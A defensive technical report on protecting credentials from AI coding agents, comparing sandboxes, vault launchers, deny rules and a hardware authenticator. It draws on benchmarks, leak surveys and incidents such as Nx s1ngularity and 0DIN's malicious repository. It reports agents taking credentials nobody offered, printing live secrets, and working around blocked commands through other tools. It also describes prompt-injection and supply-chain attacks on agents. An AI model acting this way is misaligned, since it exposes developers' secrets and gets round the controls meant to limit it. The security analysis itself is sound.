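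Unless TLS termination is on, Claude Code's proxy relies on the host name that the program gives it and can't check where the encrypted request is going. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach a host that isn't on the list by disguising the destination, and recommends a proxy that inspects the traffic if this risk matters.

### Commands that leave the sandbox

Developers can list tools that don't work in Claude Code's sandbox under `excludedCommands` to run them outside it, but these are often the tools with the most powerful saved logins. Docker is incompatible with the sandbox. On macOS, `gh`, Google's `gcloud` and the infrastructure tool Terraform may fail to verify certificates, and Git can't connect over SSH.

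A command excluded from the sandbox has the developer's full access to files and the network. It also uses its stored login, so a developer who masks GH_TOKEN and then excludes `gh` undoes much of the masking. The risk is greater if the command runs a file in the project, because the agent can edit that file first. Cardwell warns of a similar problem when a sandboxed agent is allowed to run Git on the developer's machine, since Git can run scripts stored in the repository.

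A command that isn't on that list can also leave the sandbox. If it fails inside, Claude may ask to run it again outside, and an existing allow rule for that command approves the retry without a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents these retries, and `failIfUnavailable` stops Claude Code from starting when the sandbox can't. Together, they remove the two most likely ways for the protection to disappear unnoticed.

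Tests that need DATABASE_URL are harder to accommodate. Claude Code can mask just the password inside the address, but most database drivers ignore the proxy and so can't connect. The developer could run the tests outside the sandbox, but a malicious package would then have full access again. On Linux, a better solution for many projects is a test command that starts its own temporary database. A sandboxed command can reach servers it has started itself, and the temporary database's password would be useless to a thief.

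Setting up a sandbox takes longer than writing a deny rule. Linux users have to install bubblewrap and socat, which carries traffic to the proxy. On recent versions of Ubuntu, they also have to change a system security policy. Developers then have to find out which folders and domains their tools need, mostly by seeing which commands fail.

In return, the agent can interrupt developers less often. Anthropic reported 84% fewer permission prompts in its internal use of the sandbox. That reduction depended on running sandboxed commands without prompts, so developers who want a similar one now have to turn on automatic approval. Turning it on seems reasonable once the credential settings are in place, but with the default read access, the agent could read the developer's keys without asking.

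### Keys that the agent can use but nobody can copy

A credential proxy keeps the token from the agent, but the token still exists on the developer's machine. It is a bearer secret, so anyone who copies it can use it from anywhere. Malware running under the developer's account outside the sandbox may be able to find it.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes replacing these tokens with something closer to a passkey. When a person logs in to a website with a passkey, the site sends a random challenge, and a security chip or similar device signs it with a private key that works only for that site. The site never receives the key, and the browser, rather than the person, identifies the site. Agents can't use ordinary passkeys because each login requires a human gesture, such as a fingerprint.

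In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator holds the agent's keys in secure hardware. An agent that publishes packages would work roughly as follows:

1. The authenticator creates a key for the package registry, and the registry stores the public half.
2. The developer uses their own passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the services and actions the agent may use, those that need fresh approval, and an expiry date.
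3. The agent asks to publish a package. The harness tells the authenticator which service is at the other end of the connection, so a hijacked model can't misstate it.
4. The authenticator checks the mandate. Since publishing needs fresh approval, it sends a summary to the developer's phone, and the developer approves that one action.
5. The authenticator signs the registry's challenge. The registry checks the signature, mandate and approval, then issues a short-lived token that works only together with the agent's key.

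Ganesan derives the design from four classes of failure in past incidents. The table compares it with a sandbox and credential proxy:

| Failure class | What goes wrong | Sandbox with a credential proxy | Agent Authenticator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient bearer secrets | The agent and other local programs can read a credential that works from anywhere | Hides the secret from the agent, but a copy remains outside | The key can't leave the hardware |
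| In-agent controls | Safeguards run inside the process they are supposed to restrict | The operating system and proxy enforce the limits from outside | A separate program checks each request |
| Over-broad scope | The credential allows more than the task needs, for longer | Depends on the token and on what the proxy checks | The mandate limits services, actions and time |
| Missing attribution | The service can't distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's | The proxy can keep a log, but the service usually sees the developer's token | Each action has a signed record naming the agent and the person responsible |

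Ganesan says vaults and proxies solve only part of the first problem. That seems a little ungenerous, since a proxy outside the sandbox also moves control outside the agent, and one that checks branches limits what a token can do. The criticism that the secret can still be copied is fair, though.

The design would not eliminate misuse. A hijacked agent could still do anything the mandate permits without fresh approval, and developers might approve requests on their phones as carelessly as they do in a terminal. On a laptop, the authenticator also has to distinguish the agent's requests from those of malware running under the same account. The hardware can't make this distinction, so the authenticator relies on a software check of which program started which, and someone with administrator rights could defeat that check.

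Ganesan had not built a full version by November 2026, and services would have to accept the new kind of login or rely on adapters to existing ones. An SSH agent already provides a limited version of the idea, and some SSH keys are stored in hardware that requires a touch for each use. For most other services, developers still have to choose between giving the coding agent a token and keeping the token behind a proxy.

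## Controlled tests of what agents read and what stops them

How much the four tiers matter depends partly on how often agents try to get credentials nobody asked them to use. Two benchmarks from May 2026 give some idea of this, although neither measures ordinary use.

### Credentials that agents take unprompted

In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues gave four agents harmless tasks, turned off approval prompts and recorded any action that went beyond the request. Thirty of the 500 scenarios tested for what they call credential hoarding, such as searching the shell history or writing a password into a .env file. Claude Code overstepped in 26.7% of these runs, Codex in 16.7%, the open-source agent OpenHands in 10.0% and Google's Gemini CLI in 9.3%. The ranking means little because there were only 30 scenarios and the agents ran with different mixes of models.

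A second benchmark from an overlapping team shows that such rankings are unstable. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 harmless tasks, and agents overstepped in 19.5% of them. OpenHands had the lowest overall rates in the first benchmark but the highest in the second, at 36.2% on average. The second benchmark also counts any unexpected new or deleted file as overstepping, and it concentrates its runs on the kinds of scenario that have already led agents to overstep. *SNARE* therefore describes its results as rates at which its tests could provoke the behaviour, not rates a developer should expect.

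One of its scenarios asks the agent to move an old database to a new layout and reuse the existing configuration. The project folder contains an .envrc file with made-up production credentials. All four agents opened it and copied the production database's address into the migration script instead of referring to the variable by name. The request to reuse the configuration arguably invited them to open the file. The clearer mistake was copying the address into a script that a developer might well commit to source control.

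Whether a test counts exposing credentials as a failure depends on which harm it measures. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a run in which an agent's GitHub token fails while it is trying to open a pull request. The agent then searches every credential store it can find and prints live secrets into the conversation. The scoring guide covers only whether the agent acted under someone else's identity, so it doesn't count this as a violation, though a developer worried about exposure would.

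These tests are good evidence that agents sometimes take credentials without an attacker's encouragement. They can't show how often this happens in normal work, because researchers designed the scenarios to tempt the agents and made the secrets easy to access.

### Whether written rules held

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested whether written rules restrain an agent. In October 2026, four agents worked on small programming projects with no rules file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of about the same length. The agents ran in containers that could reach only the model provider and a mock service. Dhuri turned off the permission prompts and Codex's own sandbox to measure the effect of the file alone.

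Three of the agents (Claude Code, Codex, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) also faced four kinds of temptation:

- A permitted address refused the request, while an older, forbidden one would have completed the job.
- The agent's token didn't work, but a more powerful token lay in a file that the task didn't require.
- Text in the project told the agent to send its token to another address.
- A project file recommended an unfamiliar package that the agent didn't need.

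For these scenarios, Dhuri added a rule about the relevant temptation to the rules file. Each combination of agent, project and file version had one scored run, giving 15 runs per temptation for each version.

OpenCode used the stray token in all five runs without a rules file and in four of five with the neutral file. With a file that prohibited using any credential not provided for the task, no found token reached the service. In one of those five runs, however, OpenCode tried to send an administrator's token from a backup file to a forbidden address, and a filter in front of the service blocked the request. Counting that attempt, the comparison is five of five runs without a rules file against one of five with the rule. This suggests the rule helped, but ten runs of one agent can't establish by how much. Claude Code and Codex never used the stray token, so the rule had no room to improve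 their behaviour.

The filter checked requests against a list of forbidden ones, without using a language model. It blocked all 11 forbidden requests that agents attempted, which occurred in five of 90 runs. All five runs were OpenCode's, three without a rules file and two with one. The perfect record is limited evidence of the filter's effectiveness because Dhuri wrote both the temptations and the list.

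Dhuri had planned to test the agents with and without the filter, but a mistake in the launch script left the filter on in every run with the rules file or with no file, except in the package scenarios. The study therefore can't show how often the rules file alone would have stopped a forbidden request from succeeding. The mistake affects the stray-token result less, because the filter let the token through to addresses that weren't on its list.

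Written rules can also have unwanted effects. Codex's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. It had applied a rule about payments and other repeatable requests to parts of the programs where the task hadn't asked for it. The other three agents read the same rule more loosely, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

Instructions in the prompt may help somewhat, but the size of the effect varies widely. In 76 paired scenarios, Qu and colleagues found that Claude Code with one model never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch. When they removed that text, it overstepped in 17.1% of runs. In their larger benchmark, where other task details also varied, the difference for the same agent and model was only 2.6 percentage points.

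Most written security rules can't be fully converted into deny rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) compared the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files with Claude Code's built-in controls. By the strictest standard, only 4.4% of the rules had a control that covered the whole rule without extra code. A deny rule can block a command that opens stored credentials, but no built-in control can enforce "never commit secrets", because none of them checks the contents of a commit. Yan didn't run any agents, so the figure measures how enforceable the rules are, not how often agents break them. The search also missed about a third of the rules in a sample of files.

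### Four real keys left in by accident

The tokens Dhuri planted were all fake, but the test program also accidentally left real API keys for OpenAI, Google, Groq and DeepSeek in every agent's environment. In one run, OpenCode listed its environment and printed all four keys.

This was one of the runs in which the token didn't work, so the agent may have been looking for another credential. The output went to the model provider along with the rest of the conversation. No agent used another company's key, and Dhuri found no sign of the keys in requests to the mock service. In this report's terms, this was an exposure with no known leak or misuse beyond it. Dhuri revoked the keys afterwards.

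One case among 348 valid runs is too few to estimate how often agents print their environments, but it shows how easily agents can inherit secrets, even in an experiment about security boundaries that ran in containers with almost no network access. That isolation wasn't designed to remove environment variables. If each agent had started with only a short list of permitted variables, this command would have exposed at most the key for the agent's own model, instead of four keys.

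### Two probes of Claude Code

Small tests by practitioners can also be informative if they check a specific claim. In August 2025, Freitag denied Claude Code permission to read .env and tried several ways to access it. The rule blocked the built-in Read tool, and directory listings left the file out. But in version 1.0.85, an ordinary read-only shell command printed the contents without a prompt. By October, Freitag had repeated the test in version 2.0.22, and Claude Code detected the protected file in the command and asked before running it.

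According to Anthropic's current documentation, a Read deny rule now blocks recognised commands that name the file instead of asking the developer, which is more protection than Freitag found in either version. Freitag also found that when reads were denied, the agent could still write to .env with the developer's approval. The rule now prevents this for the built-in Edit and Write tools.

Freitag also observed a behavior that probably depends less on the version. When a rule blocked a shell command for creating a file, Claude Code proposed using its file-writing tool instead. It was only trying to finish the task, but an agent that responds to refusals this way will tend to find gaps in a list of rules even without an attacker.

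In the second probe, a trace published by Claude Code Camp showed that a read restriction in Claude Code's sandbox settings did not apply to the Read tool. Anthropic now documents this limitation, and *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes how, in harnesses generally, a sandbox that wraps only subprocesses doesn't affect tools that run inside the harness's own process.

A single trial can disprove a claim such as "the agent can't read this file", but it doesn't measure how often an agent would try. The next release may also change the result, as Freitag's retest shows, so developers who check their deny rules with a harmless file should repeat the check after each update.

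### Judging each action as the agent works

No published experiment from 2026 seems to have given the same agents the same tasks under each of the four tiers (a clean environment, a vault launcher, deny rules and a sandbox). The closest is *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026), which compared fixed rules about tool calls with a system that controls what programs do once they are running.

AgentBouncer works with system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Suppose the agent runs a tool that claims to check a patch but also tries to delete a system file:

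1. The tool asks to delete the file, and the operating system pauses the request.
2. AgentBouncer looks for an earlier decision about the same request and checks a list of 60 harmless kinds of access. Neither covers the deletion.
3. A language model receives the developer's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for it and the request. It judges whether the deletion is necessary for the task and whether it is safe.
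4. The model refuses. The deletion fails with a permission error, but the tool can still check the patch.

A proxy decrypts web requests so the model can also judge their destinations and contents. A typical task involved about 28,000 decisions, but only eight needed the model.

Joos and Pradel assume that the developer, the harness, the operating system and the model provider can be trusted. Attackers can put instructions in the task description, supply a malicious tool, plant a script on the machine or poison the project's code. Joos and Pradel paired each of 85 harmful goals with each of these four routes, for a total of 340 attacks. During the attacks, the agent worked on real bug reports from open-source projects.

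The table compares AgentBouncer with some of the alternatives they tested. The last two columns come from runs without an attack.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Normal tool calls that failed because of the defence | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | – | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules about tool calls | 28.8% | 25.9% | 63.5% |
| Drift: a model checks tool calls against a plan | 83.5% | 1.0% | 67.1% |
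| AgentSentinel: a model reviews actions after they happen | 33.8% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 0.25% | 72.9% |
| AgentBouncer's fixed list alone | 0% | 13.9% | 8.2% |

AgentBouncer refused something during 3.4% of normal tool calls, but most of the programs handled the refusal. It added 47 seconds and less than half a cent in model costs to tasks that otherwise took about a minute. That delay would irritate a waiting developer but hardly matters for an agent working unattended.

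AgentSpec resembles a set of deny rules, and its results are consistent with the weaknesses described for such rules. It caught most of the injected commands, but 89% of the attacks through malicious tools succeeded because nothing in the tool call looked suspicious. One of its rules blocked every use of Python, which explains much of the disruption. A developer's own rules could perform better or worse than these.

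The last row shouldn't count against ordinary sandboxes. The fixed list stopped the agent from editing the project's files, and an agent that can't edit code will solve few programming tasks. Claude Code's sandbox allows these edits by default.

AgentBouncer looks better at stopping credentials from being leaked than at stopping them from being read. In one attack, a program read a configuration file and tried to send it to an unknown server. The model allowed the read in three of the four versions but refused every upload. Most of the 36 attacks that succeeded were steps that aren't clearly harmful alone, such as reading a potentially sensitive file. The model has instructions to refuse access to keys and credential files unless the task needs them, but an injected task description can make the access seem necessary. The threat model treats the model provider as trusted, so a secret that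 enters the context counts as a harm only if it is then sent somewhere else.

The 10.6% figure may also understate how often determined attackers would succeed. The secrets were fake, which probably makes little difference at the system-call level, but the attacks came from an existing collection and were not adapted to AgentBouncer. Attacks that added text to the task description succeeded about twice as often as the others (14.1% against 7.1%). AgentBouncer's decision model also reads that description, so an attacker who knew about AgentBouncer could write the injected text to persuade both the model and the agent. Joos and Pradel tested only one agent program, and they recommend using AgentBouncer alongside least privilege.

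## Measurements of leaked secrets in public code and agent add-ons

Counts of real secrets in public places show where credentials end up when nobody is running a test.

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets (ones written directly into code or configuration) on public GitHub in 2025. This is the largest count, but it is too broad to be of much use here because it includes secrets leaked without an agent's involvement. Leaked credentials for AI services rose by 81% to about 1.28 million, but more people were also using those services, and GitGuardian notes that leaks may reflect human mistakes as well as AI failures. Counts of secrets in files that belong to agents are smaller but more informative.

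### Commands that Claude Code saves with the password in them

If a developer answers a permission prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves an allow rule in .claude/settings.local.json, a settings file inside the project. Sometimes the rule is a pattern, such as `npm test *`, and sometimes it is the exact command, including any password in it:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
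      "Bash(PGPASSWORD=example-password psql -h db.example.com -c 'select 1')"
    ]
  }
}
```

Apiiro, a software security company, searched public GitHub for this file in the first three days of November 2026. It found 104,185 copies, and 1,122 of them (about 1.1%) held at least one secret, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's "Don't Ask Again" File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). To count as a secret, a value had to match a known key format or be a password or token next to a public server's address, and an AI reviewer had to agree. Apiiro didn't try any of the credentials, though one company it notified confirmed that its key still worked.

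Apiiro's total of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories also includes other files:

| Where the secrets were | Secrets |
|---|---|
| Current copies of settings.local.json | 1,379, in 1,122 files |
| Only in older versions of that file | 734, in 509 repositories |
| Shared settings files, saved agent conversations and similar files | 426, by subtraction |
| Total | 2,539, in 1,994 repositories |

InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) instead gives 1,122 secrets in the local settings files and another 1,160 elsewhere, for a total of only 2,282. But 1,122 is the number of files, not secrets. Replacing it with the number of secrets in those files, 1,379, gives 2,539, which matches Apiiro's total.

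Database passwords were the most common kind of secret, with 379, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). The others included 122 powerful keys for the database service Supabase, 43 SSH logins and 23 Amazon cloud keys.

Longer files were much more likely to contain a secret. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Apiiro found secrets in one in ten files over 8 kilobytes, but in fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. This is probably because approvals accumulate. An exact rule matches only one command, so a developer who approves five different database queries may save the same password five times.

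These files leak secrets, and they are usually also evidence that the secrets were exposed to the model. The model writes the command that the developer approves, so a password in that command must normally have been in the model's context already.

### How a local file becomes public

Claude Code tries to keep the file out of source control. When it first writes the file in a Git repository, it adds the file's name to a list of files that Git ignores everywhere on that computer. It doesn't change the project's own .gitignore, so the protection doesn't carry over when the project is copied to another computer. The ignore rule also has no effect if the file is already in the repository, and it may be missing if the developer turns the folder into a repository after the file is written.

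Agents seem to have committed some of these files themselves. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories Apiiro traced, a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed the file. Cornelißen writes that Claude Code's commit instructions warn about .env and credentials.json but not about its own settings file.

In half of the affected repositories, the file had been public for at least 217 days. Deleting it leaves the older versions in the repository's history, and 211 forks (other users' copies) of 74 repositories contained the same secrets as the originals. Apiiro therefore advises developers to first replace every credential the file has ever held, then start cleaning up.

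IT Post reports that the secret scanners gitleaks and TruffleHog found secrets in 564 and 643 of the 1,122 files, respectively. Using both would have caught 907 files and missed 215. Scanners are good at recognising keys with a distinctive format, but a password after `PGPASSWORD=` can look like any other word. Filters on environment variables have nearly the opposite weakness, since they check the name and ignore the value.

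TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes a scan that the security company Lakera ran before Apiiro's, covering about 46,500 packages on npm, the JavaScript package registry. Lakera found the settings file in 428 packages, and 33 of the files contained live credentials. That is about one in 13, a much higher rate than on GitHub, but the two scans covered different projects and may have defined a secret differently.

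### Anthropic's response

Users had been reporting the problem since August 2025. An automated bot closed the first report after 60 days without activity, and Anthropic didn't reply to any of the three that followed, according to Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026).

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, responded to Apiiro's study on Hacker News on 7 November. He wrote that Claude Code "has not done secret scrubbing" in the past and that Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent leaks, possibly including a basic secret scanner. By 8 November Anthropic had announced neither a fix nor a date for one.

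Cherny also argued that Claude Code sets git to ignore the file when it creates it, so people must have created and committed the public copies by hand. The 539 repositories with commits co-authored by Claude make this doubtful as a general explanation, although some developers may have told Claude to commit everything in the folder.

Cherny also advised using auto mode, in which a classifier reviews commands, instead of maintaining permission rules. This should mean fewer saved approvals. But auto mode can still ask about a sensitive command. A reader pointed out that the answer could save a secret in the same way, and Cherny called this a "good catch".

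### What would have kept the password out of the command

A vault launcher is the tool most relevant to this leak. If the agent runs the query through `op run`, the approved command and the saved rule can both refer to the password without containing it. Cornelißen similarly recommends commands that use a variable name such as `$DB_URL`.

Cleaning the shell environment does less to prevent this leak. Without a deny rule for .env, it could even make the leak more likely, because an agent that finds PGPASSWORD missing may copy the password from .env into the command.

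A sandbox wouldn't stop Claude Code from saving the rule, because the harness writes the settings file itself. Masking could leave a worthless placeholder in the command instead of a real token, but it wouldn't work for most of the database passwords, because few database drivers support the proxy.

### Skills that print their own credentials

Skills can also leak secrets, even when the agent does nothing unusual. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026. A search of their instructions and code for signs of careless credential handling left 3,156 candidates.

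They then ran each candidate with Claude Code in a container, using fake credentials with unique markers. They tested each skill three times on a normal task and three times with a prompt injection in the material it processed. After reviewing the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously, the researchers concluded that 520, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials. They attributed 437 of these cases to carelessness and 83 to malice.

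Most of the careless leaks came from debugging code that the author had forgotten to remove. One skill for Google Workspace shows how a printed secret reaches the model:

1. The skill's script logs in to Google and receives an access token and a refresh token, which can be exchanged for new access tokens.
2. A leftover line prints both tokens to standard output, the channel through which a program normally displays its results.
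3. The harness adds that output to the conversation, like any other tool result, and sends it to the model.

If a developer ran the program by hand, the same line would only show the tokens in their own terminal. When an agent runs it, the model provider also receives the tokens, and hidden instructions in a web page could later make the agent repeat them. The researchers confirmed with a prompt injection that this was possible.

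Debug output of this kind accounts for 1,007 of the 1,371 vulnerability issues (73.5%), counting only the careless skills. One skill can have many issues, so the share of skills is a clearer measure. Of the 437 careless skills, 352 (80.5%) exposed information this way.

The study's figure for exploitable leaks needs more caution. In the abstract, the researchers report it as "89.6% of leaked credentials", but it is the percentage of affected skills (466 of 520). They describe these skills as leaking during normal execution, yet they classified 237 of the 520 as leaking in at most one of the three normal runs and needing a prompt injection to qualify. The other 283 (54%) leaked in at least two of the three normal runs, which seems a better estimate of how many leak reliably in routine use.

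Per-process injection does little to keep credentials out of debug output, because a skill limited to the one credential it needs can still print it. The `op run` launcher masks the secrets it supplied, which would help with an ordinary API key. It presumably wouldn't mask the Google tokens, because Google issued them after the script had started. A credential proxy gives the script only a placeholder, so the script can't print the real key, but the proxy may pass on a new token in the service's reply.

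The researchers recommend that harnesses remove recognisable credentials from output before it reaches the model. This filtering would probably catch many API keys but miss ordinary passwords, much as the scanners did in Apiiro's study.

Malicious skills require different protections. One skill advertised weather forecasts, but its code read the user's credential file and sent it to an outside address. Reviewing the skill's description wouldn't have revealed this. Starting the agent with no secrets in its environment variables wouldn't have helped either, because the credentials were in a file. A sandbox that blocked access to the file or the outside address would have prevented the leak, provided the skill's code ran inside it.

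In another 107 skills, some of which also had other problems, the developers had hardcoded their own credentials in the published files. Protections on the user's machine can't prevent this. About 72% of these cases showed signs of AI-assisted development, such as a commit message mentioning Claude or Copilot. The researchers suggest that AI tools may be spreading insecure habits, but they don't report what share of skills without hardcoded credentials showed the same signs, so it is hard to know whether 72% is unusual.

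All the skills came from one marketplace, and the study doesn't weight them by how many people use them. The rate among the skills developers actually run could therefore be much higher or lower than the 3.1% rate among published skills. The analysis also followed credentials more closely through Python and JavaScript code than through code in other languages, and could miss a secret that the code copied from one variable to another.

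### Keys in MCP configuration files

The case for per-process injection is clearest for MCP configuration files. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) counts 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. Google API keys made up 19.2% of the valid secrets and PostgreSQL database addresses 14%. Keys for web search and scraping services were also common.

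Developers often leak these keys by following setup guides. GitGuardian found that popular guides recommend putting API keys directly into configuration files, command-line arguments or database addresses.

The way MCP servers log in also encourages this. The security company Astrix surveyed 5,205 open-source MCP servers in 2025 and found that 88% needed credentials. It found that 53% used static keys, which generally work until someone revokes them, and only 8.5% used OAuth, in which the user logs in and the service issues a token with limited permissions. The survey covers how servers are designed to authenticate and doesn't count leaks, but a developer with a static key has to store it somewhere, and the configuration file is the obvious place.

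With a launcher such as `op run`, a developer who commits that file by mistake publishes only a reference to the key. Exporting the key in `.zshrc` would also keep it out of the file, but the agent would inherit the key. A deny rule or sandbox might stop the agent from reading the file, but neither prevents the developer from committing it.

The launcher doesn't stop an MCP server from writing its token to a log or returning it in an error message. Wider use of OAuth wouldn't stop that either, as the Google Workspace skill shows, though a leaked token with narrow permissions and a short life would do less damage. Anthropic has fixed a smaller leak in Claude Code, whose commands for listing and inspecting MCP servers used to print secrets. Those commands now hide any credentials that appear in headers and URLs, and leave references to environment variables unexpanded.

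### Leaks that public counts miss

Public repositories contain only some of the leaked secrets. GitGuardian estimates that internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain a hardcoded secret, and about 28% of incidents begin in collaboration and productivity tools. None of these counts would include a production password that an agent printed during a private session, unless somebody later published the conversation. The counts measure leaks, so they are very weak evidence of how often agents read secrets.

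Apiiro's 1.1% is the share of already public settings files that contained a secret, not the share of Claude Code users who leak one. The sample leaves out developers whose computers ignored the file as intended, so the rate among users could be far lower. But private repositories and local disks may hold many more files with secrets.

No study here compares developers who use a vault launcher or sandbox with similar developers who don't. The counts can show that a secret was in a file where a launcher would have put a reference, but not how many leaks the launcher would prevent in practice. Some developers would misconfigure the launcher, and those who install one are probably already more careful.

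Apiiro, GitGuardian, Lakera and Astrix all sell security products, so they benefit from reporting large numbers. This doesn't make their counts wrong, but it is a reason to check what they include. GitGuardian's figure for MCP files falls by more than 90% if it includes only valid secrets. Apiiro's figure might also fall, but Apiiro tested none of the credentials it found, so the size of any drop is unknown.

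## Case reports: three failures and one layered setup

Counts of leaked secrets seldom show how the secrets leaked. Individual cases are more useful for this, but some are better documented than others. Several security companies analyzed the malicious code from the Nx compromise of August 2025, while the only source for a password leak from November 2026 seems to be one news article.

### Nx: install code that used the agent

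On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building and testing JavaScript projects, on npm. Nx had 4.6 million downloads a week at the time, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). The malicious versions stayed available for just over five hours, according to *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025). The attack is called s1ngularity because the public GitHub repositories that received the stolen data had "s1ngularity-repository" in their names.

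The attackers first stole the token Nx used for publishing. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) traces the theft to a flaw in one of Nx's automated jobs on GitHub. According to Snyk, a malicious commit on 24 August changed a job so that it sent the token to the attackers' server. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) dates the incident to mid-September and attributes it to phishing emails sent to package maintainers. That date can't be right, because other companies published their analyses in August, so Okta may have confused two attacks.

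On a developer's machine, the attack went roughly as follows:

1. The developer, or an agent, installed one of the malicious versions. As JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) explains, npm then ran a script from the package automatically.
2. The script checked the operating system and stopped if it was Windows, according to Docker.
3. On macOS and Linux, it searched the usual places for credentials.
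4. It also looked for the command-line agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with permission prompts turned off and told it to list files whose names suggested cryptocurrency wallets, private keys or .env files.
5. It uploaded what it had found to a public GitHub repository.

Ganesan puts the total at 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines. Within days of the leak, on 28 and 29 August, an attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public.

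Kurmi calls this the first documented case of malware that used AI command-line tools, while Gooding and colleagues call it one of the first. It's unclear how much the agents added, because the total doesn't separate the files they found from those the script found itself. GitGuardian points out that the later Shai-Hulud 2 attack took far more secrets without manipulating an agent. The agents were probably a convenience for the attackers, who mainly relied on credentials that any program on the machine could read.

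### The assistant that couldn't find its configuration file

On 22 November 2026, the technology site TechRadar reported that an AI coding assistant had leaked live passwords during a routine code review. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) says the assistant couldn't find its configuration file and collected all of the computer's variables instead. TechRadar's headline also describes an assistant that admitted to leaking production passwords and tokens for a personnel system after reading entire configuration files in ten sessions. It is unclear whether these are the same incident.

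The original source is also unclear. TechRadar tagged the article with NordLayer, a security company, and AI Scout, its product for monitoring how employees use AI. The same journalist had covered AI Scout a month earlier in *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). NordLayer therefore seems the most likely source, though the tags don't prove it, and the company would have a commercial interest in the story.

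Without a technical report, it is hard to know where the passwords went. "Leaked" could mean that they entered the model's context, which would be an exposure, or that they reached someone outside the company. The assistant's admission doesn't show which happened, because a model can give a plausible account of its own actions without checking a log.

The behaviour is believable, because in Dhuri's experiment an agent whose token didn't work listed its environment and printed four real API keys. The repetition over ten sessions is also believable, since corrections don't carry over between sessions unless something saves them. TechRadar's summary attributes the repetition to agents' lack of "institutional memory". A developer who removes a password from the environment doesn't have to rely on the agent's memory.

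### 0DIN's ordinary-looking repository

In June 2026, 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems, published a demonstration titled *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026). Claude Code's only task in it is to get a newly downloaded project running. It reads the setup notes, installs the requirements and tries to start the program, which stops with an error message that names a setup command. Claude Code runs the command, as a developer probably would.

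The command starts a script that looks up a value on the internet and runs it as code. The attacker controls that value and uses it to open a remote session on the machine under the developer's account. The terminal shows only two ordinary lines about setup.

The attacker can then read every exported secret and install a way back in. They can also change the hostile code at any time without touching the repository. Hall and Engelbrecht suggest that an attacker could spread the link through a job advertisement, a tutorial or a chat message.

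They also write that the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner or human reviewer would catch the attack. That seems too strong, because the repository contains the script that runs whatever it receives from outside. A careful reviewer could object to that script without knowing what it will receive, and Claude Code could have read it too.

Hall and Engelbrecht don't report how many attempts they made or which permission settings they used, so their demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often. They recommend that agents show developers what a setup command will run, including the contents of any scripts and anything those scripts download. This would help with a short script, but few developers would read everything that a large project runs during installation.

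### One token for every repository

The Nx compromise is one of five incidents that Ganesan tabulates:

| Incident | What happened | Root cause, according to Ganesan |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP prompt injection (2025) | A malicious issue in a public repository led an agent to copy private code into a public pull request | One token covered every repository the user could reach |
| Comment and Control (2026) | A crafted pull-request title hijacked several agents in automated jobs, which leaked secrets through the code host | The agents' environment contained secrets, and the agents treated untrusted text as instructions |
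| Coding-agent exploits (2025–2026) | Crafted branch names leaked tokens, settings files in repositories bypassed trust prompts, and agents escaped limits on writing files | Controls ran inside the agent, where a repository's contents could disable them |
| Nx s1ngularity (2025) | Malicious packages collected credentials and used local agents to search for more | Any local process could read the tokens and keys on disk |
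| Shai-Hulud (2025–2026) | A worm stole npm and GitHub tokens and published itself in packages the victims maintained | Long-lived publishing tokens worked from any machine |

In the GitHub MCP incident, unlike the others, nobody had to steal the token. The agent read the private repositories and published their contents through a connection the developer had set up for it, so keeping the token out of the agent's context would not have prevented the leak.

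### Which tiers would have helped

None of these reports includes a test of the four tiers against the failure it describes, so the table's entries are inferences from how each tier works. Each entry assumes the developer had configured that tier well and relied on it alone.

| Failure | Clean environment | Vault launcher | Agent's rules | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx s1ngularity | Less damage | Less damage | No difference | Prevented, if the install ran inside it |
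| November password leak, if the passwords were in variables | Prevented | Prevented, if the developer also removed the exports | Little difference | No difference, unless it removed or masked the variables |
| 0DIN demonstration | Less damage | Less damage | No difference | Prevented |
| GitHub MCP prompt injection | No difference | Prevented, but only with a token for one repository | Less damage, if the harness asked before publishing | No difference |

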